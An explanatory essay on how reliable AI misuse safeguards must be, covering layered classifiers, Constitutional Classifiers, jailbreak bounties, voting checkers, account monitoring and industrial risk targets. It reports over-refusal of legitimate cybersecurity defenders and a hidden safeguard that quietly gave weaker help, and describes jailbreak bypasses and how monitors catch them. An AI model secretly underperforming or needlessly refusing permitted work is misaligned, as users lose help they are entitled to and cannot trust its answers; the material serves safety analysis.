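Once causes the layers share account for 10% of misses, a third layer with the same weakness adds almost no protection. Adding layers can't reduce the miss rate below the share of requests that gets past every layer. A developer who wants five nines has to get that share below one in 100,000.

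Safeguards can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the wording of a request. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without any classifier, monitoring or account review. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities this way, though it did not think such states were prioritising the attempt.

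### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Bell's duplicated processors showed that redundancy works for hardware. Software engineers once hoped to gain reliability in a similar way, by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. But hardware wears out at random, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this doesn't mean design mistakes are independent too.

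Butler and Finelli cited a 1986 experiment against this hope. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

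Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. Yet on some inputs as many as eight failed at once. Even if all 27 had failed independently on 1% of inputs, which is more than any of them did, the chance of eight failing together anywhere in the million tests would have been only about one in 5,000.

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it.

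The idea has come back now that language models can write extra versions cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). For refusals, there is good reason to expect a model and its safeguards to share causes of failure. A company often builds its classifier from a smaller model in the same family as the one it guards, so the two probably have more in common than the 27 students did. Even models from different companies share weaknesses. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of 18 models failed on the same variant of an easy question.

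### A filter for story endings

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, ran an early test of whether a classifier could make catastrophic failures very rare. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used fan fiction as a harmless stand-in. A language model took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured.

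The researchers set the classifier to reject any sentence it scored at 0.18% or higher for injury. At that setting it missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences, or 3.1 nines, though with so few misses the true figure could be anywhere from 2.5 to 4.0. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. Filtering reduced the share of injurious sentences in the test set from about 2.4% to roughly 2 in 74,000.

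Rejecting so much harmless text did little to lower the quality of the stories, because the system could generate another sentence instead. Human raters preferred the filtered stories 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. If a chatbot's classifier blocks a user's question, the system can't substitute another question, because the user wanted an answer to that one.

Redwood also hired people to find sentences that fooled the classifier, and retrained it on what they found. This roughly doubled the time they needed to find another, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, so an attacker would still have succeeded within an hour. The classifier missed 2 of 2,447 ordinary sentences both before and after the retraining, so a test on ordinary inputs would not have revealed that it had become harder to fool.

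### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic applied the same idea to real weapons questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. Language models then wrote many example requests and answers for each kind, and the researchers used these to train two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

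For the first version, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the testers' prompts, adding the layers one at a time.

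| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0.8 |
| Safety training | 14% | 0.9 |
| Safety training and request classifier | 2% | 1.7 |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 2.3 |

The attacks did badly even against an unprotected model, probably because many testers had reworded their questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. Against these attacks, safety training added almost nothing and the classifiers added about one and a half nines. The answer classifier stopped three-quarters of what got past the request classifier. Determining how far the two share weaknesses would also require knowing how much the answer classifier stops on its own.

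One tester seemed to have succeeded, but Anthropic found that the classifier had correctly flagged the output and a software error had then let up to 128 more tokens through. Bell had a similar problem in its exchanges, where faulty recovery caused more downtime than broken hardware.

This version was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a second version, focused on chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted content and smaller classifiers. Against kinds of automated attack that were absent from its training, it cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the first version, although they are often quoted together with the second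 version's figures.

### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had since found ways around the 2025 design, partly because its second classifier checked answers without the requests that led to them. The researchers tried three replacements. The first is an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request. The second uses a small classifier to screen exchanges and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The third, the production system, does the first screening with a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity. Because the model has already computed that activity, running a probe can take about 20,000 times less computation than running even a small separate model.

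| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production system adds less than 1% to computing, which is much less than the 2025 design if that still added about 24%. The fall in refusals is smaller than the paper's introduction suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the original 0.38% there, but their own measurements show that the updated 2025 design had already reduced the rate to 0.073%.

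The evidence that the production system is harder to break is even weaker, because it rests on a single discovery. If the system were as vulnerable as the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The figure of one in 198,000 measures the effort needed to find a method that gets most of the test questions answered. Whoever finds the method can use it again, so the figure is not a failure rate of 5.3 nines. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the production system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the system with two classifiers, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

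Adding a layer that works differently helps more against common causes of failure than adding another copy of a good one. On roughly 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe's judgements matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' judgements matched each other, even though the researchers had trained all of them on much the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

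Error rates also depend on how the layers are combined. Take two classifiers that each miss 1% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, with independent errors. If a flag from either is enough to block a request, together they miss 0.01% of harmful requests and wrongly block about 2% of harmless ones. If blocking requires a flag from both, they miss about 2% and wrongly block 0.01%. A low-compute screen that passes only suspicious requests to a better classifier is closer to the second arrangement, because a harmful request that the screen fails to flag never reaches the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the probe to pass on about 5.5% of all traffic, over a hundred times as much as the system finally refuses.

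### Voting and trying again

Several checks might help more than one. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts an answer and n checkers, also language models, vote on whether to approve it. If at least k approve, the user gets the answer. Otherwise the model writes a new draft and the checkers vote again.

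Let b be the share of drafts that are bad, and let P(bad) and P(good) be the chances that a bad or a good draft wins the vote. Then

failure rate = b × P(bad) ÷ [b × P(bad) + (1 − b) × P(good)]

The denominator is the share of drafts that are approved. If one check takes c times as much compute as one draft, the average compute per answer, measured in drafts, is (1 + n × c) divided by that share.

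In one of Watts and Sokol's two tests, a customer-service bot had to keep a password secret, and one prompt made it leak the password in 11 of 50 tries, or 22%. A single checker approved 18% of the leaking answers and 95% of the safe ones. With six checkers and three approvals required, a leaking answer passes 8% of the time and a safe one almost always, so the formula predicts that 2.2% of approved answers will leak the password. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but its predictions match its own formula only for three.) Watts and Sokol ran the system until it had approved 1,000 answers, and 32 of them, or 3.2%, leaked the password. In the other test, a user pressed a model to change a correct answer to a maths problem. The model gave a wrong answer 62% of the time without checkers and 15.6% of the time with them.

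The gain is under a nine in each case, at roughly 12 times the usual cost for the password and 6.6 times for the maths problem. By the more cautious of two estimates, each further nine would add 10 to 13 times the cost of an unchecked answer. Because these costs add rather than multiply, a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost only 109 to 160 times as much as an unchecked answer. Google's engineers, by contrast, reckoned that each improvement in reliability might cost a hundred times as much as the one before.

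That projection extends about ten orders of magnitude beyond anything the two researchers tested, and it depends on the checkers' votes being independent for any given draft. It also requires that the draft with the highest approval rate be safe. Suppose one leaking answer in 100 is so well disguised that checkers approve it as often as a safe answer. Adding voters can't filter it out, because no approval threshold separates it from the safe drafts, and the password bot's failure rate levels off at about 0.28%, or 2.6 nines. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee that the most approved draft is safe when the number of possible answers is astronomically large.

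The condition is more plausible for harmful requests than for most tasks, because a plain refusal is always available and checkers should approve it readily. Voting also avoids much of the harm of false alarms. In the password test, only one of the 137 drafts that the checkers rejected was safe, and the customer would have received another draft in its place. But Watts and Sokol used one prompt per test and models that were old by 2026, and nobody seems to have tried the scheme on real harmful requests at the scale that five nines would require.

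### Shortening the life of a weakness

No repair can take back a harmful answer, but a developer can repair the weakness that produced it. The availability formula then applies after all:

share of time exposed = time to fix ÷ (time until the next weakness + time to fix)

Suppose attackers find a new serious weakness 90 days after each fix. If the developer takes ten days to fix it, the service is exposed 10% of the time. A fix within a day reduces this to 1.1%, and a fix within an hour to 0.05%. Exposure begins when attackers start using the weakness, even if the developer doesn't yet know about it, so slow detection can cancel out the benefit of a fast fix.

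Reviewing whole accounts helps detect misuse because serious misuse usually takes many requests. A monitor that flags only 1% of harmful exchanges has an 87% chance of flagging at least one in 200, if its misses are independent. Repeated attempts therefore make detection more likely, even though they help an attacker get past refusals. Account review works less well against someone who spreads requests over many accounts. Anthropic requires businesses that use Fable 5 to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks that run across many requests. It has since offered large customers a system that keeps the data on the customers' own servers. Anthropic doubts that anyone can rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

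Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and on June 12, 2026, three days after the model's launch, the US government put export controls on it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and access returned on July 1. That is at least two nines against one known attack. The drawbacks were more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, and 19 days without the model.

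Anthropic says the weakness did little damage because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Not every bypass deserves an emergency response, and Anthropic has proposed a five-level severity scale. The rating depends on how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures against the most severe bypasses as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

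### Why so many alarms are false

A very accurate classifier can still be wrong half the time it flags a request. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests (0.1%) are harmful. A classifier that catches 99.9% of the harmful ones flags 999 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,000 legitimate requests, that adds another 999 flags, so half of all its flags are wrong. For nine flags in ten to be right, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one legitimate request in 9,000.

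The rarer the harm, the more messages a classifier flags for each real case. An earlier example assumed that 430 of ChatGPT's 4.3 billion daily messages were requests about weapons of mass destruction. A classifier that flagged 0.05% of that traffic, the rate of Anthropic's production system, would stop about 2.15 million messages a day to catch at most 430. That is 5,000 flags for every real case, even though the average user would see only one flag in 2,000 messages.

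Lowering the threshold to catch the last few harmful requests further raises the number of innocent requests caught for each harmful one, because most requests near the boundary are innocent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug. Scientists developed it by isolating toxic parts of snake venom, and their questions would have looked much like a poisoner's.

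### What Fable 5's users gave up

Anthropic accepted many false alarms when it launched Fable 5. Its own apps automatically make the switch to Claude Opus 4.8 described earlier, while the API blocks the request unless the customer has set up such a fallback. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch, but as Vals AI's near-total refusals showed, the burden fell almost entirely on people who work in biology and cybersecurity.

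Other testers had similar trouble. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 switched models on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index, and on about 35% of those in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8, the fallback model, answered the blocked questions, and 56% when Vals AI counted them as failures. With a capable fallback, a biologist whose question is wrongly blocked gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so the developer can use a more sensitive classifier.

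Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it gave several reasons for making that margin wide. Building a precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the great majority who never ask about biology. Anthropic's tests also suggested that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Finally, the margin limits the harm from small failures, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic said the bypasses reported by the end of June were of this kind.

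Anthropic also tried a hidden safeguard. When Fable 5 detected work on building competing frontier models, it at first gave weaker help without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false positives. Interconnects objected that a model which quietly becomes less intelligent is misaligned. Within days Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, warning that false positives might increase. A secretly weakened answer is also more harmful than an open refusal in one respect, because the user doesn't know to look elsewhere.

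The false alarms have since become less common. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards in its coding tool. Part of that drop comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. The biology announcement says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests but gives no miss rates from before and after the change. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in switches came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more lenient one.

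Many requests are still blocked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises against using either version for professional biology research or drug development, and tells people who do security work to expect frequent switches. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything. This is meant to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, but legitimate users whose requests trigger the same classifiers are charged too.

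### When a refusal does the harm

Most needless refusals waste a little time, but some leave people without help while they are trying to prevent damage, and those should count as safety failures. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, examined 2,390 real exchanges between models and students who were defending live computer systems against professional attackers in an American competition. Models refused 12.2% of the students' requests outright, which is 0.9 nines on legitimate requests, and gave unusable answers to some of the others.

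| Defenders' task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

Refusals were most common on some of the most critical tasks, apparently because of their vocabulary. Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. Explaining that the work was authorised also made refusal more likely. When Campbell's team removed such explanations from a set of refused requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

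A model has some reason to discount a claim of authorisation, since an attacker can type the same sentence. But the claim is a sign of guilt only if attackers make it more often than defenders do. The study dates from March 2026, before Fable 5, so its rates don't describe current models. It does test the kinds of work that developers say they want to allow. In July, Anthropic listed reverse-engineering malware, responding to incidents and analysing logs among the benign uses that its classifiers are not meant to block.

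If a wider margin blocks 100 more legitimate requests for each harmful answer it prevents, it reduces total harm only when a harmful answer does more than 100 times as much damage as a needless refusal. For biological weapons, it is easy to believe that the benefit outweighs the harm even at 5,000 to one, when most of the people refused are students who can get an answer from a slightly weaker model. This is much less clear in cybersecurity, where a refused defender may be trying to get an attacker out of a hospital's network, and the attacker may be using another model without such safeguards.

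Campbell proposes establishing authorisation outside the conversation, where a user can't simply assert it. Anthropic does this through programmes that give vetted security staff and life scientists access to models with looser safeguards. If harmful requests are much rarer among approved users, nearly all the alarms they set off will be false, and a developer can reasonably raise the threshold for flagging their requests. A stolen or dishonestly obtained account then becomes a common cause of failure, because it gets past the vetting and faces weaker classifiers.

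## How low a failure rate is low enough?

A developer has to decide how much harm is tolerable before it can say how many nines a model needs. Chemical plants and airlines have used explicit limits on harm for decades, and those limits get stricter as the possible accident gets worse.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for automatic protective systems, such as shutdown valves. An engineer estimates how often an accident would happen without the protection and how often one would be tolerable. The ratio of the two rates determines how often the protection may fail. If a tank would burst once in ten years without protection and the limit is once in 10,000 years, the protection must cut the risk a thousandfold, so it may fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

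The standard groups these requirements into four safety integrity levels. The limits below are for failure on demand and come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a training guide. The standard also has a second scale, measured in dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Failure on demand | Nines | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 to 2 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
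| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 2 to 3 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3 to 4 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 4 to 5 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Five nines is the strict end of the highest level, and ordinary equipment falls well short of it. In the Association's worked example, three pressure sensors and a controller with spare modules operate two valves, either of which can stop the flow. This system fails on one demand in 777, which is level 2. Most failures come from the valves. About 90% of the valves' share comes from the assumption that a tenth of faults disable both valves at once. A more cautious calculation, in which yearly tests miss some faults, gives one failure in 295 demands.

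A language model can pass on one scale and fail on the other. The chatbot in earlier examples received 430 requests a day about weapons of mass destruction. If it gives harmful help once a year, it has 5.2 nines per request, which is better than level 4 requires on the on-demand scale. But one failure a year is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is too high for even level 1 on the hourly scale. According to Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, the on-demand scale is for systems that have to act at most once a year.

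The per-hour scale is too strict for language models, because most harmful answers don't lead to a disaster, whereas a valve that fails under constant demand soon causes an accident. But the on-demand scale is too lenient, since it doesn't account for the number of requests. A developer therefore has to do the calculation behind the table rather than pick a level from it.

### One in a billion per flight hour

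Aviation regulators require each catastrophic failure condition, one that would normally destroy the aircraft, to have a probability below about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" conditions, which may kill a few people, and about 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones, which may injure some.

According to their guidance, aviation regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit from the accident record of older aircraft. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the limit by 100 to get 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

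The aviation standard DO-178C sets a level of rigour for developing software instead of a failure rate. Software doesn't wear out. It fails when an input triggers a mistake in the program, and Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can run enough tests to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. Under the standard, software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 71 objectives, and software whose failure would be minor must meet 26. At the strictest level, developers must trace the code to written requirements and show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome.

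This approach has a weakness, which is that nobody has shown how much a given amount of rigour lowers the failure rate. It is also hard to apply to language models, because no line of code contains the decision to refuse a request. But a developer can test whether a model reaches five nines per request, at least on a fixed set of requests, so AI companies have less excuse than aircraft makers for not measuring their failure rates.

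### As far as reasonably practicable

Meeting a limit doesn't always end the duty to improve. British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court ruling about a coal mine, an employer may skip a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, set numerical limits for this duty in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in almost all circumstances. It usually requires no further precautions when the risk is below one in a million. Between these levels, the employer must keep reducing the risk until further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the risk they would remove. For a major industrial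 site, the regulator also treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance is above one in 5,000.

### Working a target backwards

The same reasoning gives a target for refusals. The expected-harm formula, rearranged, is

required failure rate = tolerable harms a year ÷ (harmful requests a year × chance that a failure leads to harm)

The example below again assumes 4.3 million harmful requests a day, a tenth of them for help with petty scams. The two chances of harm are the invented ones from the earlier table. It also assumes that society will tolerate 10,000 scam victims a year, each losing a small sum, and one weapons disaster in 10,000 years.

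| | Petty scams | Weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests a day | 430,000 | 430 |
| Harmful requests a year | 157 million | 157,000 |
| Chance that a failure leads to harm | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harms a year if the model refused nothing | 1.57 million | 16 |
| Tolerable harms a year | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Required failure rate | 1 in 157 | 1 in 157,000 |
| Nines | 2.2 | 5.2 |

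The grave category needs three more nines than the mild one. Its tolerable number of harms is 100 million times smaller, which alone would require eight more nines. But weapons requests are 1,000 times rarer than scam requests, which reduces the difference by three nines, and each failure is 100 times less likely to lead to harm, which reduces it by another two.

The weapons column also shows a problem with the inputs. It implies that a model that refused nothing would cause 16 disasters a year. People have had access to models with weak or no safeguards for years, and no such disaster has happened. Those models were less capable, but at least for them, the assumed chance of harm, the assumed number of requests, or both are probably much too high.

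Small changes in judgement move the target a long way:

| Change to the weapons example | Required failure rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 157,000 | 5.2 |
| A failure leads to harm one time in a million | 1 in 1,570 | 3.2 |
| Ten times as many weapons requests | 1 in 1.6 million | 6.2 |
| Society tolerates one disaster in a million years | 1 in 15.7 million | 7.2 |
| Five equally large companies share the limit | 1 in 785,000 | 5.9 |

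The last row divides one limit among many possible causes, as aviation does. A company that takes the whole limit for itself is assuming that nobody else will add to the total.

A reasonable person could defend anything from three to seven nines for weapons requests, so the calculation can't settle the target. But people who use it have to state which input they disagree about. The calculation also shows that a growing service needs a stricter target. If a model's traffic doubles and the mix of requests stays the same, the model needs another 0.3 of a nine to keep the same yearly risk.

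### What developers and regulators require

Few developers or regulators have published a maximum acceptable failure rate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists elements that the leading companies' policies share, such as conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations and some form of outside accountability, but it does not list a maximum failure rate.

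OpenAI states its requirements in words rather than numbers. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote that safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious use. Two people could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model meets either standard. By August 2026 the company considered its rulebook outdated and was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

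Since then, OpenAI has turned towards safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, takes this definition from a British defence standard. It aims for safety cases that show the risk of misuse is "tolerably low", but "tolerably" still needs a number. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, deals with the risks of training a model, not with refusals. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

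OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before the model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. Outside parties test the protections against misuse. OpenAI has a figure for how fast it can stop a research model's output (35 seconds), but the article mentions no limit on how often a released model may help with a weapon.

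Anthropic's draft severity scale rates a jailbreak by the damage it makes possible and does not measure how often a model fails. Anthropic adds up scores for the four factors described earlier, and each of the five levels is several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the result but not lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores zero, regardless of anything else. In one of the company's examples, a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. That would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it rates zero today because every scanner detects it. A failure-rate target would need a similar adjustment, because the chance that an answer leads to harm changes as other tools improve.

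Governments have mostly asked companies to set their own limits. The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) requires signatories to define and justify criteria for acceptable risk, but it prescribes no refusal rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation* (2025) also leaves any numerical threshold to the developer. It sets out five steps: the developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, collects evidence, plans further checks after release, and argues that all this is enough.

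OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company complies with the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines a systemic risk as one where a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Britain's limit for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency of once in 5,000 years, while OpenAI's definition sets none.

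One developer, xAI, has published a numerical limit. Its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) requires that before release a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. That is 1.3 nines, about four nines short of the target in the example above. If the test questions were typical of real ones, a model just under the limit could answer 21 of the 430 weapons requests a day. The limit is lax, but outsiders can at least check it and argue for a stricter one.

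### From attackers' effort to expected harm

A target failure rate per request assumes a stable mix of requests, but attackers change the mix by sending more of the requests that work. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* by measuring how much time the safeguards add to an attack. The paper comes from Redwood Research, the training programme MATS and the UK AI Security Institute, and follows the institute's five steps.

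The imagined developer first has experts write the requests that a person pursuing one particular kind of attack would need answered. Paid testers then try to get the answers from the protected model, in any order and by any means. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours. The developer tests account bans separately and adds the delay they would cause, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend too little time looking for other weaknesses.

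The next step turns hours into harm. The model considers novices with less than $30,000 who spend over two weeks on an attack. Experts estimate how many such people try each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would do. Then

yearly risk = attempts × damage per success × average chance of success

The average is over the different lengths of time people persist. Safeguards are assumed only to slow people down. A novice asks the same questions as they would without safeguards, but each one takes longer, so they make less progress in the same number of months.

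Suppose 20 people try each year. Half give up after one month and the other half after six. Getting around the safeguards takes two hours for every hour of useful work, so someone gets as much done in six months with the protected model as in two months with an unprotected one, and as much in one month as in ten days. All the chances of success are invented.

| | Success within 1 month | Success within 6 months | Successes a year |
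|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.11 |
| Unprotected model | 1% | 5% | 0.60 |
| Protected model | 0.2% | 2% | 0.22 |

The unprotected model adds 0.49 successes a year, or one about every two years. The protected one adds 0.11, or one every nine years. The developer multiplies the added successes by the damage and compares the result with a threshold set in advance. (The paper's formula for the risk with no AI model contains the success curve of the unprotected model. This looks like a misprint, because the added risk could then never be above zero.)

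The threshold also sets a deadline for repairs. Clymer and colleagues used example figures to simulate all safeguards failing at once. The risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to finish their projects. A developer that promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. The one-month figure is arbitrary. The argument also fails for any harm that someone could cause within days or with only a few answers.

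This argument doesn't use a refusal rate. A model could fail often and still pass if each failure takes an attacker enough time, while one weakness that everybody can copy could keep a model with five nines from passing. That seems right for deliberate misuse, but it doesn't suit the case of someone in a suicidal crisis, who isn't trying to get past any safeguards.

The model from Clymer and colleagues requires more guesses. They call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can make them conservative. One assumption is that AI affects risk only by saving time. Another is that the testers are better at evading safeguards than real novices, which is why Clymer and colleagues insist on paying testers well for successes and giving them no shares in the company. But overly cautious evaluations that keep "crying wolf"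 would burden companies for no benefit.

### A strict limit for catastrophes

Some people want catastrophic risks kept below a fixed limit, however much this harms the product. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports a former OpenAI safety lead's view that releases need "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

One argument for a fixed limit is that a company judging each release case by case will do so under commercial pressure. Nobody can check its estimates of harm, and it can always find an assumption that makes the risk look acceptable. A limit agreed in advance is harder to argue around. Another argument is that one catastrophe could outweigh every other harm the model does, so no later success would make up for a mistake.

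Critics can answer that a strict number would be false precision. No developer can demonstrate nine nines, and even at five nines the result depends on which requests are in the test, so a company under pressure could meet the limit by choosing easy ones. This is a good objection to putting a refusal rate into law. It is weaker against a limit on the yearly chance of disaster, like aviation's, because a developer would have to derive its own refusal rate from that limit and defend every step.

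### Weighing harm against lost benefit

The alternative is to add nines only while their benefits outweigh their drawbacks, which affect even people who do nothing suspicious. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and could slow, pause or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

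Suppose a stricter classifier needlessly blocks 100,000 more requests a day, each costing the user one dollar's worth of time. That comes to $36.5 million a year. In return, it cuts the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill 100,000 people from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. This saves 90 lives a year on average, at about $400,000 each. US agencies usually put the value of preventing a death at somewhat over $10 million, so the classifier is well worth its cost.

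Suppose both chances are 100 times lower. The classifier would then save 0.9 lives a year at about $41 million each, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The British test might still require it, because a cost about four times the benefit is not obviously "grossly" disproportionate.

Of the three approaches, only weighing costs and benefits counts the loss to defenders whose work a model refuses to help with. Any fixed limit also involves some such comparison, even if it is hidden. For weapons, however, the result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of 100. The people who benefit may also not be the people who would die, and the company estimating the risk makes money if its estimate is low. The method works well for scams and other common harms, where the inputs are much better known.

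### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the question. They argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether an answer is harmful depends on what somebody does with it, which a model usually has no information about. The same persuasive email can be marketing or the start of a fraud, and a model that refused to write any email a fraudster might use would be worthless. They conclude that defences belong mainly where the harm would happen, for example in the filters of email services.

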